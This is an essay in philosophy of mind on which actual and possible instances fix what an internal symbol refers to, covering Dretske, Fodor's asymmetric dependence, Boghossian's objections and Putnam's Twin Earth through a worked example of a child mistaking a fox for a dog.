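# Which possible instances of a thing fix what an internal symbol refers to

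## How causal theories of reference work and where possible causes enter

A causal theory of reference is meant to explain how a state inside a mind or a machine can be about something outside it. When a person recognises a dog by sight, something physical happens in her brain, perhaps a particular group of neurons firing, and that event stands for dogs. Causal theorists hold that it does so because dogs cause it in the right way, and they then have to say what the right way is. Philosophers, several of them at the University of Wisconsin, developed the modern versions from the 1970s onward.

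A *symbol* is a type of internal state, such as a firing pattern, that can stand for something, and a *tokening* is one occurrence of it. The *content* of a symbol is what it is about, which here mostly means its referent, the kind or property it stands for. An *instance* is a particular thing that belongs to the kind, and it may be actual or merely possible. The neighbour's terrier is an actual instance of the kind dog, and a puppy the terrier might have had is a merely possible one.

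Merely possible instances matter because a symbol for dogs refers to all dogs, and nobody meets more than a small fraction of them. A causal theorist therefore has to count dogs that would cause the symbol if the thinker met them. She could count only the dogs, foxes and toy dogs that the thinker could in practice meet, or any that the laws of nature allow, and the choice can change what the symbol refers to.

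### Causes, content and error

The older rival to causal theories is the resemblance theory, on which an idea is of a dog because it is like a dog, as a picture is. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, knew of only two naturalistic proposals, resemblance and causation, and thought resemblance certainly wrong. Resemblance is symmetric, while representation is not. Resemblance also can't settle which individual is represented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this in its account of Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper opened the modern discussion. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is of Judy because of the part she played in producing it.

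"Naturalistic" here means that the theorist may not use any word that already presupposes meaning. This rules out the easiest repairs, such as saying that a symbol for dogs refers to whatever the thinker *takes* to be a dog, since taking something to be a dog is what the theorist is trying to explain.

Suppose that dogs cause a certain symbol and that a fox occasionally causes it at dusk. We would ordinarily call the fox case a mistake, but it is one only if the symbol means *dog*, and a bare causal theory gives no reason to think it does. Every cause in this example is either a dog or a fox, so the symbol correlates better with *dog or fox* than with *dog* alone. If content follows correlation, the symbol means *dog or fox*, and the thinker at dusk was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. There are other unwanted causes besides foxes. A dose of LSD might activate the same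 neurons, as might the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?". The pattern of light that every visible dog casts on the retina is also an unwanted cause.

Fodor argued that causal theories struggle to explain how a symbol can be false. A picture can show a unicorn, but a merely possible thing cannot cause anything. So if whatever causes a tokening of a symbol is also what makes it true, that thing must have been present, and no tokening can be false. Fodor thought his Wisconsin colleagues had not yet found a way around this argument, though he did not claim it was decisive.

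### Dretske's definition of information

The most developed of the Wisconsin theories was Fred Dretske's. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* he replaced the bare notion of a cause with lawful dependence, an idea he took from the mathematical theory of communication. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

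P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the source, F is some condition of the source, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The clause about k alone excludes what the receiver already knew from the information a signal carries. Her knowledge can also add to that information. For example, if a chess player knows that her opponent's knight could only have gone to one of two squares, then when she learns that it did not go to one, she also learns that it went to the other.

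Dretske's requirement that a signal give a probability of 1 to carry information is strict. If a stopped clock reads 6:30 all day, someone who glances at it at 6:30 in the evening gets the right time but not the information. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog essay from The Informational Turn, puts the relevant probability at 1 in 1,440, one for each minute of the day. Dretske had reasons for rejecting a lower threshold such as 0.9. A signal could then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both. Information could also be lost along a chain in which every link met the threshold, since two links at 0.91 each can leave only about 0.83 from end to end. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, still thought the requirement was a mistake that took Dretske from the real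 world of experience into an idealised one.

Dretske defended his view by restricting which possibilities count. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster or a god could interfere. If all these possibilities counted, no instrument would ever carry information about anything. Engineers hold such conditions fixed when they assess an instrument. Dretske did the same, calling them *channel conditions* and treating the probability that they vary as 0. He conceded that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what one may hold fixed.

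*The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates Dretske's definition into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. A probability of 1 corresponds roughly to truth in every admitted possibility in which the signal occurs, so the definition has no definite result until someone decides which possibilities to admit.

Information in this sense is never false, so Dretske appealed to learning to explain how content can be false. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects her mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, that structure means *bird*. If the child later says "bird" when she sees an airplane, she has misrepresented it.

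Fodor replies that a child who calls an airplane a bird after her lessons would presumably have done so during them, had one flown over. If that possibility counts, the lessons tied her symbol to anything that is a bird or an airplane, so her later remark is true. The teacher would have corrected her, but appealing to the teacher's intentions brings meaning back into the explanation. The objection works only if the possible airplane counts, which it does not for a theorist who considers only what happened during the lessons.

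### Why actual causes do not suffice

A theory that leaves out possible causes altogether faces a difficulty, because any symbol has a finite history. A three-year-old may have met two hundred dogs, all of them pets living within ten miles of her home. Her history fits *dog*, *pet dog* and *local dog* equally well, yet her symbol also applies to a stray in another country.

Dretske faced the same problem with water. Every sample from which a child learns the concept contains oxygen, so he had to explain why her symbol does not mean *oxygen*. He answered that she would not respond to rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. This shows what she was sensitive to all along, even if nobody runs the test. Similarly, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. It carries no information about the room next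 door, even when both rooms are at that temperature.

This is consistent with Fodor's remark that merely possible things have no effects. A dog that a child never meets does nothing to her, but her disposition to respond to it is actual. Fodor accordingly included "nomically possible counterfactual tokenings" (those that the laws of nature permit) among the facts that fix representation on a causal theory.

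Statements about what would happen are counterfactuals, and philosophers usually explain them with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On the analysis that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker made popular, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the worlds where A happens that are most similar to the actual one. "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" can be true even though there are worlds in which she strikes it in a room without oxygen, because those worlds are less similar to the actual one. Similarity is vague and depends on context. *Counterfactuals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives the example of New York and San Francisco, which are alike in living costs but not in topography. Lewis later proposed an order of priorities for judging similarity: first avoid large breaches of natural law, then match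 the actual facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoid small, local breaches. Critics have found cases that this order gets wrong, and there is no agreed measure of similarity.

### A schema and five domains

The common core of these theories fits in a line:

S refers to K only if instances of K in domain D would cause S.

S is a symbol, K is a kind (unrelated to Dretske's k), and D is the *domain of instances*, the set of actual and possible instances that a theorist counts. The line states a necessary condition, with two provisos. First, the instances must appear in suitable circumstances, since a dog in thick fog will not cause S. Second, D must contain at least one instance of K. Logicians treat a generalisation as true when there is nothing it applies to, so without this proviso a symbol would meet the condition for every kind that has no instances in D.

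The schema also runs in the opposite direction from Dretske's definition. It requires that dogs cause the symbol, while his definition requires that the symbol never occur without a dog. Barry Loewer's counterfactual version of the definition shows this direction clearly: given the background conditions, if the signal were to occur, the source would have to have been F. A dog that the thinker fails to recognise is therefore a problem for the schema, while a fox that she mistakes for a dog is a problem for Dretske's definition.

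Widening D therefore has mixed effects. It helps to exclude kinds that are too broad. If a child has met no animals but dogs, *animal* passes the test on her history, but it fails once D includes cats that would not cause her symbol. But a wider D also brings in more foxes at dusk. It could even make the right answer, *dog*, fail the test, because the laws of nature allow a dog that looks just like a sheep and so would not cause the symbol.

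Five choices of D cover most of the ground. "Practically reachable" is a label of convenience and not an established term.

| Domain D | Instances that count | An example for a city child's dog symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Actual history | Those the system has already met | The terrier next door |
| Practically reachable | Those the system, as it is and starting from where it is, could meet through its input channels | A dog across town |
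| Nearby | Those in possible situations that differ little from the actual one | The puppy her parents almost bought |
| Nomically possible | Those the actual laws of nature allow, however remote | A dog of a breed that will never exist |
| Metaphysically possible | Those in any way the world could have been, other laws included | A dog in a world with different physics, if there could be dogs there |

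An *input channel*, such as eyes, a camera or a stream of text, is a route by which the world can affect a system's symbols.

Some of these domains contain others. Whatever has happened is nomically possible, and whatever is nomically possible is metaphysically possible. Reachable instances are also nomically possible, since nobody can encounter an instance that is impossible under the laws of nature. The nearby domain includes actual history, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.

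Other sets of instances are not nested. The instances a person has met can include some they can no longer meet, such as the colours seen by a man who went blind at forty. The instances a person could meet overlap with those in nearby possible worlds, but neither set contains the other. The ultrasonic call of a bat in the garden occurs in the actual world, the nearest of all, but people cannot hear it. A clerk who has never left Leeds could fly to Mongolia and meet a herding dog there, though on many measures the world in which she does so is not close.

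A nearby world can be nomically impossible. Lewis's priorities permit small violations of law in the closest worlds, since a small miracle may be the smallest departure from actuality that changes the present while leaving the past the same. The instance in such a world can still be nomically possible. A fox that wanders past because of a miracle, for example, is an ordinary fox, which the laws allow. Whether the nearby domain extends beyond the nomic one therefore depends on whether D contains whole situations or only the sorts of thing found in them.

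### Out of reach, and in contact at a distance

A system may be unable to detect a thing because the thing is absent or because the system has no channel for it. Dodos are an example of the first case, since human eyes would register one if there were one to see. Radio waves are an example of the second because they pass through every living room without any human sense responding to them.

When a thing is merely absent, it can still be true of the system as it stands that the thing would cause the symbol, so widening the schema's domain brings the thing back in. When the thing has no channel to the system, widening the domain doesn't help, because more instances would have no more effect than the present ones. One would have to alter the system, for example by adding an aerial, and the altered system might not have the same symbol. A language model that has learned only from text is in this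 position with regard to dogs, which are plentiful but can affect it only through what people write.

Contact with a thing is *direct* when the thing itself acts on an input channel, and *mediated* when the system receives only traces of the thing or reports about it. Dretske's xerox principle applies to mediated chains: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, the sound that reaches someone's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, so the sound also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button.

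The principle holds only when each link in the chain meets the standard of probability 1. Footprints in snow may meet it, but human testimony often does not. Where testimony does, something must ensure that the people in the chain report the facts accurately. For maps, Dretske credited the fidelity of the map-makers. The distinction between direct and mediated contact is also less sharp than it seems, since light and a retina come between a thinker and even the nearest dog. Starlight is a hard case because it can arrive after the star has gone. The distinction is still worth drawing because mediated contact greatly enlarges the practically reachable domain, which can then include dinosaurs, through their fossils.

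### Where the question already appears

The question of which possible instances count has no settled name, but philosophers have discussed parts of it under other names. Epistemologists discuss *relevant alternatives*, the possibilities that a person must be able to rule out to know something. An alternative can be relevant even if it is improbable. In Dretske's example, someone sees Jimmy come through the door but could not tell him from his twin, Johnny. If Johnny's coming home at that hour is a relevant possibility, the observer does not know that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny rarely comes home then.

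Stampe's theory of content appeals to *normal conditions*. The rings in a stump represent the tree's age because a tree adds one ring a year in normal weather. He granted that drought years can make the count wrong, and that rings could have other causes, from borers to "an omnipotent evil tree demon". Fodor doubted that anyone could say which conditions are normal without first saying what the thing is for. His example was a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. He saw no reason to call one of these the content and the other a background condition.

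Advocates of *teleosemantics*, the view that content depends on biological function, take up that demand for a purpose and often find the purpose in natural selection. In a review titled *A Mark of the Mental*, Martinez calls Karen Neander's 2017 book of the same name the first book-length defence of the "producer" version of the view. A theorist who relies on selection gives weight to the actual history of a lineage rather than of one animal. If ancestral rabbits survived to breed because they froze at the sight of dogs, the dogs that count for today's rabbits are the ones those ancestors met. Fodor's later proposal, on which foxes cause the dog symbol only because dogs do, leaves the domain of possible causes wide and ranks the causes within it.

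## A fox mistaken for a dog

Suppose a girl called Nell learns to recognise dogs when she is three. Her father points them out on walks and corrects her when she calls a sheep a dog. In time, a firing pattern in her brain, S, occurs when she sees a dog and not when she sees a sheep. Years later she sees a fox at dusk from forty yards away, and S occurs. In daylight she would have known it was not a dog, but at dusk the two look alike to her. Nearly everyone would say that she has made a mistake. A causal theorist has to reach the same verdict using only facts about what causes S or would cause it. Whether the theorist can do so depends a good deal on which foxes, actual or possible, the theorist counts.

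### What the lessons fix

On Dretske's account, Nell is like the child who calls an airplane a bird, because her lessons had already settled what S means. He treated lessons as special because a teacher makes sure the signals reaching the pupil are strong enough to carry the relevant information. Nell's father shows her dogs close up and in good light. Once she has learned from these, weaker signals, such as an outline at dusk, can also cause S.

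Dretske also needed a rule for which piece of information a structure represents, because one signal carries many. He points out that any signal carrying the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is a circle or a square. Similarly, a clear view of a dog carries the information that the thing is a dog or a fox. In Fodor's summary, a structure represents the most specific information it carries about its object. In Nell's lessons, that information would be that the object is a dog.

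Fodor called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He doubted that anyone could say when learning stops, and he noted that the account gives no way for an innate symbol to be false. But his main objection, the one about the airplane, applies even if the lessons ended at a definite time and Nell made no mistakes during them. Her eyesight did not change when the lessons ended, so a fox at dusk would also have caused S the week before. If that possibility helps fix what S refers to, then S applies to the fox and Nell is not mistaken.

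The objection rests on an encounter that never happened, but Fodor thinks Dretske cannot dismiss it for that reason, because Dretske relies on such encounters himself. For example, Dretske holds that if a planet contains two kinds of water, a symbol learned from one kind refers to both, since the other kind would also have caused the symbol if the learner had encountered it.

The reply that Nell's father would have corrected her makes the content of S depend on his intentions rather than on what S correlates with. It also assumes that he would have recognized the fox. If it had fooled him too, he would have praised her instead.

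Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concluded that learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation in Dretske's theory.

### If there were no foxes to meet

Suppose instead that Nell grew up in New Zealand, which has no wild foxes, and saw her first one after moving to England at twenty. A fox would still have caused S if she had seen one during her lessons. But a theorist who counts only what Nell could have met at the time can ignore this, so Fodor's objection fails. The objection succeeds if Nell grew up in an English suburb, where she could have met a fox but happened not to.

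This has an odd result. Two girls with the same lessons and the same brains could see the same fox from the same fence, and S could occur in both. The girl from New Zealand would be wrong and the English girl would be right, because of animals that neither had seen as a child. Causal theorists already accept that a thinker's surroundings help to determine what she thinks about, so the result isn't absurd, but it is still hard to believe that the English girl has made no mistake.

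The limit also has to apply to what Nell could meet at the time of her lessons. When she mistakes the fox for a dog, it is forty yards away, so it is within her reach. The same is true of anything that causes a real error, so a limit to what is reachable at the moment of use never excludes the cause. To exclude the fox, the theorist would have to set the limit at an earlier date and say when Nell's learning ended, which Fodor doubted anyone could do.

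English dogs were as far out of the young Nell's reach as English foxes. If neither counts, S fits *New Zealand dog* as well as it fits *dog*, and Dretske's rule appears to favour *New Zealand dog* because it is more specific. Dretske answers this sort of worry by saying that if all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a neural state can still depend on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic. In the same way, S depends on a thing's being a dog and not on its being in New Zealand. But the reason for saying so is that an English dog would have caused S, and an English fox at dusk would have caused it too. A theorist who counts enough possible cases to include the English dog therefore also includes the fox.

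A theorist could count only actual encounters, rather than possible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such theory, which Robert Rupert published in 1999 for symbols that stand for natural kinds. For each kind, the theory takes the share of a thinker's past encounters with its members that caused the symbol. The symbol refers to the kind with the highest rate. In the encyclopedia's example, one kind causes a symbol on four of six occasions and another on three of three, so the symbol refers to the second kind even though the first has caused it more often. If Nell has met many foxes, mostly in daylight, their rate will be low and S will refer to dogs. But suppose she has met two hundred dogs, of which 190 caused S, and only one fox, which caused S at dusk. The rate is 95 per cent for dogs and 100 per cent for foxes, so on this simple count S refers to foxes. Rupert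 could require a larger sample, but he would then have to say how large.

### Normal conditions

A theorist might instead count only what causes S under normal conditions, which for sight could include good light, a short distance and an unobstructed view. This excludes dusk but keeps foxes in the domain. Foxes seen in daylight do not cause S, so they do not become part of what it refers to. A limit to situations Nell could meet would still include the fox at dusk, because dusk comes every evening.

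Normal conditions also exclude hallucinogens and electrodes, but not everything a causal theorist would like to exclude. For example, S may well occur when someone asks Nell what kind of animal is named Fido, and being asked a question is normal.

Suppose, though, that only dogs cause S in normal conditions. These dogs are all in good light, so S could mean *dog-in-good-light* instead of *dog*. If it did, Nell would be making a mistake whenever she recognised her own dog at dusk. The theorist needs some reason beyond the causal facts to treat the dog as part of the content and the light as background, because S depends causally on both.

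Fodor also argued that even if S means *dog* in good light, it doesn't follow that S means *dog* in bad light. It might mean *dog* by day and *dog or fox* at dusk. His example was Stampe's tree stump. Suppose wood-boring insects made the rings and left visible tooth marks. It isn't clear why these rings should misrepresent the tree's age just because normal rings would have represented it correctly. They could equally well represent what the insects did.

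The answer is easier for instruments, because people make them for a purpose. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we call the reading false because the voltmeter is for measuring voltage. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and which one it measures depends on how someone uses it. A causal theorist needs brains to have purposes that nobody intended, and in 1984 Fodor hoped to find them in biology. He saw that this implies that a belief-forming mechanism working as it should in normal circumstances produces only true beliefs. He accepted this implication, although it is close to verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in the best circumstances for finding out.

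Fodor later changed his mind, for reasons that Boghossian gives and endorses in *Naturalizing Content*. One is that natural selection can favour mechanisms that hide the truth. Another is that biological function becomes unclear exactly where the disjunction problem arises. The neurons that made ancestral rabbits freeze at the sight of dogs also made them freeze at things that look like dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander reply that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not, while Nicholas Agar answers that the neurons should then stand for a kind of predator. Foxes eat rabbits too, so a rabbit that freezes at a fox may not have made a mistake.

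The strongest objection to normal conditions is that one thought can lead to another without any error. Thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows when no cow is present and nothing is wrong with her. Nell can likewise go from thinking about wolves to thinking about dogs while lying in bed. No description of a healthy brain in good light will exclude this, because healthy brains do it all the time.

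### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he put forward in 1987 and revised in 1990, does without a special period or special conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, S means *dog* if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause S.
2. If things that are not dogs actually cause S, their causing it depends on the law that dogs cause S, and that law does not depend on their causing it.
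3. This dependence holds at a single time. If the law about dogs were to fail, the others would fail at that moment.

These laws are rough generalisations, like those in geology, that hold other things being equal. A dog that fails to cause S in thick fog therefore does not refute the law that dogs cause S.

The dependence requirement separates the dog from the fox. If dogs did not cause S, foxes at dusk would not cause it either. But if foxes stopped causing it, perhaps because Nell's eyesight improved, dogs would still cause it. So S means *dog*, and Nell makes a mistake when she applies it to a fox. The requirement also excludes the question about Fido, which on Fodor's view makes Nell think of dogs only because dogs themselves can cause S. It is also supposed to exclude *dog or fox* as the meaning of S. The law that dogs or foxes cause S would fail if the law that dogs cause S failed,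 but dogs alone could keep causing S if the law about dogs or foxes failed.

The condition about timing deals with cases in which one cause merely came before another. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell because they had first salivated at food, but nobody thinks that salivation means *food*. Similarly, a child who had at first seen only foxes could come to recognise dogs through them. Her response to dogs would then depend historically on foxes, but it need not keep depending on them once she has learned.

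Because the theory ranks causal laws and does not limit instances, foxes, pictures of dogs and questions all remain in the domain, however remote they are. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes Fodor's view that lawful relations among properties are "deeper" than counterfactual truths about individuals. A law that foxes cause S can hold of a girl in New Zealand even if there are no foxes nearby, since it concerns how foxes would affect someone like her, so her upbringing makes no difference. She and the English girl both mean *dog*, and both are wrong about the fox, which seems a better result than the limit on reach gave.

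### Which world is closest when dogs do not cause the symbol

To decide what depends on what, we have to say what would happen if dogs no longer caused S. In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam asks which possible world we should then imagine, using spoken words as his examples. He grants that if cats no longer caused people to say "cat", the most likely explanation would be that the word had come to refer to something else, and then pictures of cats would not cause people to say it either. But if pictures of cats stopped causing people to say "cat", the reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats looked like. In that case cats would not cause people to say it either, and the dependence would run both ways. Putnam suggests Fodor could reply that some biologists would still recognize a cat, so cats would at least sometimes cause people to say the word.

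Putnam thinks "soldier" is a harder case. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier", and they will continue to as long as the word keeps its meaning. If they stopped, it would almost certainly be because the word's reference had changed, and then real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who always detect an impostor, but Putnam objects that a world with such people is extremely far from ours.

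Nell's fox is an easier case for Fodor. Dogs can cause S by their appearance in daylight or their outline at dusk, but foxes can cause it only by their outline at dusk. To alter Nell's brain so that dogs no longer caused S, someone would have to disable both responses, which would stop foxes from causing it too. To stop only foxes, they could disable the response to outlines at dusk, and dogs would still cause S by day. Fodor needs this asymmetry, and we can describe it without saying what S means.

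However, it depends on altering Nell and not the dogs. If every dog looked like a sheep, dogs would no longer cause S, while foxes at dusk still would. Fodor therefore needs worlds in which Nell is different to be closer than worlds in which dogs are different. This is plausible, since altering one brain is a smaller change than altering every dog, but there is no agreed measure of closeness.

Putnam doubts that such judgements are independent of human interests. We say that a lump of sugar would have dissolved in hot coffee, even though in some physically possible situations it does not, because we regard those situations as too abnormal to matter. On his view, the person assessing the statement has to decide which situations it is reasonable to count, given what the speaker meant. He thinks we select causes in the same way. When a pressure cooker explodes, we blame the stuck valve, although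 holes elsewhere in the vessel would have prevented the explosion. If Fodor counted every contributory cause, the past behaviour of English speakers would be one of the causes of people saying "cat". Cats would not cause anyone to say the word without that behaviour, so the link between cats and the word would depend on another cause, which is the reverse of what Fodor's theory requires.

As Putnam presents it, Fodor's defence is that geologists also use causes, counterfactuals and rough laws, and nobody accuses them of bringing minds into their account of rocks. Putnam replies that geology depends on human interests in the same way. If he is right, counting only reachable instances would be no more neutral than the alternatives. Whether three-year-old Nell could have met a fox, for example, depends on whether we hold fixed her parents' savings, their plans and her bedtime.

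Putnam also gives a case in which instances are present but never cause anyone to use the word. Suppose "superbillionaire" means someone with at least a hundred billion dollars, and the half-dozen people who qualify hide the fact. The word still refers to them. Widening or narrowing the domain makes no difference, since their neighbours may meet them every day. Putnam expects Fodor to reply that his theory does not apply to words with definitions, and objects that nobody can tell which words those are without first interpreting the language.

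### Electrodes, drugs and circularity

S is a pattern of firing neurons, so a surgeon could produce it with an electrode, and a drug might produce it too. The electrode's effect does not depend on dogs causing S. If Nell's brain changed so that dogs no longer caused S, the current would still make the same neurons fire. Almost any brain event can be produced like this, so the dependence requirement seems almost never to be satisfied. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised this objection in 1994, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a serious one.

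Limiting the domain helps somewhat here. An electrode acts on Nell's neurons directly, not through an input channel such as her eyes or ears. A theorist who counted only causes that arrive through such channels could therefore ignore it, along with most drugs. Rupert answers instead that few people have electrodes in their heads and only actual causes matter. Fodor might say something similar, since the second condition concerns things that *actually* cause the symbol. Read strictly, the condition does not apply to electrodes in someone who has never had one. But this leaves patients who do have one, and it would be strange if an operation that made S occur a single time deprived S of its meaning.

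The same objectors and several other philosophers in the 1990s also charged that the theory presupposes meaning. They asked why foxes should be able to produce S, a neurochemical event, only because dogs can. The theorist cannot give the obvious answer, that S means *dog* and Nell takes the fox for a dog, because the dependence was supposed to explain why S means *dog*.

Dogs and foxes look alike, which at least partly explains why Nell's responses to dogs and to the fox at dusk would fail together. This similarity does not help with the question about Fido, which Nell hears and which has nothing in common with the sight of a dog except that both concern dogs. If she could no longer recognise dogs by sight, sound or smell, the question might still cause S through what she knows about the name. To rule this out, Fodor would need to explain why losing the link between dogs and S would also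 destroy the link between the question and S, and it is hard to see how he could do so without mentioning what her symbols mean. The similarity also suggests that S might stand for a doglike appearance rather than for dogs, which is a problem for causal theories generally.

### Boghossian's open list

Fodor said that his theory does not need a situation in which only dogs can cause S, but Boghossian argues that it does. He calls a situation *type 1* if only a symbol's referent can cause the symbol in it. The learning period and normal conditions were both attempts to describe a situation of this type.

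To apply Boghossian's argument to Nell, suppose that dogs and foxes cause S in some nearby worlds, dogs and pictures cause it in others, and dogs alone cause it in none. Dogs are a cause in all of these worlds, but that doesn't show that they are the basic cause, because a disjunctive cause would fit these worlds equally well: dogs together with foxes, or dogs together with pictures. To rule that out, Fodor needs a world in which only dogs cause S. Boghossian concludes that for Fodor, S means *dog* if dogs are the only cause of S in the closest world where S has only one sort of cause.

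He then argues that nobody can specify such a situation without using words such as "means" or "believes". In his example, a currawong, another Australian bird, can cause the thought "Lo, a magpie" in someone who believes that there are no currawongs in Australia, or that magpies sound like that, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any thought. Even at noon, Nell could see a fox clearly and think it was a dog because her uncle had told her it was a rare breed.

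A type 1 situation for S must therefore exclude every set of beliefs that could lead Nell from something else to a dog thought, and the list of such sets is open-ended. The theorist can't stipulate that Nell has no misleading beliefs, because that would describe her by what she believes. Boghossian adds that even a theorist who found the right situation by luck could never show that it was right. The theorist would have to show that it contained no misleading beliefs, and recognising a belief in purely physical terms already requires a physical account of what beliefs are about.

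Fodor had replied to an earlier version of these criticisms, which Boghossian gave as a talk in Washington in December 1988. He admitted that his theory, like those of his rivals, involves situations with a single cause. But his rivals treat such situations as possible under the laws of nature, whereas on his theory the relevant worlds are all impossible under those laws, because each breaks a law that actually connects something with the symbol. Boghossian grants this but says that it makes no difference to his argument, since the worlds still need specifying. Fodor's account is therefore far from counting only what a thinker could meet, since it settles the content of S by comparing worlds that nobody could reach, because the laws of psychology there differ from ours.

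Fodor also replied that the right world is bound to be closer than the wrong one. He was discussing water and a look-alike liquid, but the same reasoning applies to foxes. For only dogs to cause S, dogs would have to be distinguishable from everything else. For only foxes to cause S, foxes would have to be distinguishable, and Nell's disposition to use S for dogs would also have to change. That extra change makes the second world more distant. Fodor thought that one could count this change without describing it as a change of intention, so that the measure of distance would not presuppose meaning.

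Boghossian answers that the changes may differ in size. Suppose that a slight alteration to Nell's nose would let her identify any fox by its scent, but that no such slight change would let her tell dogs from wolves, jackals and coyotes. The foxes-only world would then require two small changes, one to her nose and one to her dispositions, while the dogs-only world would require one very large change. Measured physically, the foxes-only world could be the closer of the two. Fodor gets the result he wants if making each animal recognisable takes an equally large change, so that only the extra change to her dispositions matters, but there is no reason to expect that. I think this is the more damaging of Boghossian's points, because it would apply even if somebody could complete the list.

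Limiting what Nell could meet would shorten the part of the list that names possible causes of S. It would remove animals on other planets and breeds of fox that will never exist, and in a small enough place it might leave only a few dozen kinds of thing. The theorist could even put Nell in a yard with only dogs, but could equally put her in a yard with only foxes at dusk, and would need a reason to let the first yard rather than the second fix the content of S.

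The part of the list that names beliefs is harder to shorten, because Nell could easily acquire false beliefs from her uncle or from something she reads. Since her brain is finite, there may be only finitely many sets of beliefs she could ever hold, so the list might be enormous but not endless. Boghossian's difficulty would remain, because it arises for each belief separately. Even if her uncle's story about the rare breed were the only entry, the theorist would have to say in physical terms what it is for Nell to believe it, and that requires an account of what her symbols refer to.

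## Water and a look-alike liquid that no one can meet

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a look-alike that nobody on Earth has ever had the chance to come across, unlike a fox at dusk, which a child could easily meet. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, so much like ours that some of its people speak English. Its seas, lakes and rain are made of a liquid they call "water", but this liquid is a compound with a long and complicated formula, abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, added that it tastes the same and quenches thirst.

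Putnam then goes back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the liquids. Oscar, an English speaker on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. According to Putnam, "water" still referred to H2O when Oscar said it and to XYZ when his duplicate did, even though scientists would not discover this for about fifty years. He concludes that a speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what his words refer to.

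Putnam's argument was about words, but Tyler Burge extended it to thoughts in 1982, as *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* describes. When Oscar says "Water is wet", he believes that water is wet, but when his duplicate makes the same sounds, he has a belief about the other liquid, XYZ. The question of reference therefore arises for internal symbols too. Let W be the type of brain state that occurs in Oscar when he sees or drinks water. His duplicate has the same type of state, and each of them would also enter W if he met the other's liquid.

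Most philosophers agree with Putnam that Oscar is not thinking about XYZ, but Putnam did not prove it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the intuition that XYZ is not water as crucial to his entire argument. A causal theorist who shares the intuition has to explain it in terms of what causes or would cause W.

### What each domain gives

Suppose there is a glass of clear liquid in front of Oscar and W occurs. On Dretske's definition, W carries the information that the liquid is H2O only if the probability that it is H2O, given W, is 1. Assume for the moment that the laws of nature allow XYZ, and leave aside vodka and other clear liquids that Oscar could tell from water by tasting them. If every liquid that the laws allow counts, then

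P(H2O | W) < 1, while P(H2O or XYZ | W) = 1.

W then carries the information that the liquid is H2O or XYZ, but not the information that it is H2O. If only liquids that Oscar could meet in 1750 count, both probabilities are 1, so W also carries the more specific information that the liquid is H2O. Since Dretske took a symbol to represent the most specific information it carries, W refers to H2O. By the same reasoning, the duplicate's symbol refers to XYZ. Counting only the liquids each man could meet therefore gives Putnam's verdict about both men.

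However, Oscar can't reach the H2O in another galaxy either, and that is still water. For W to refer to it, the samples within his reach have to determine a kind whose members can be anywhere. In Putnam's account, something belongs to the kind water if it is the same liquid as most of what Oscar's community has called "water". Finding out whether it is the same liquid may take any amount of research. Someone in 1750 who called a flask of XYZ "water" would have wrongly believed that it was the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan.

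Putnam explains how this relation comes to apply by describing what a speaker intends when he points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker does not intend the definition to stand. Intentions already have content, so a causal theorist can't appeal to them and must explain in some other way why the local samples make W refer to H2O and not to any liquid that looks and tastes like water.

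### Relevant possibilities

Dretske defended his strict standard in chapter 5 of his 1981 book by appealing to relevant alternatives, the possibilities that a knower must be able to rule out. Other epistemologists, including Goldman (1976), had used similar ideas. For Goldman, a way of forming beliefs is reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also do so, or at least prevent false ones, in relevant counterfactual situations. In his best-known example, a driver sees a barn and believes that it is one. Whether he knows this depends on whether the district is full of fake barns that he would have mistaken for real ones, even if he never passes any of them.

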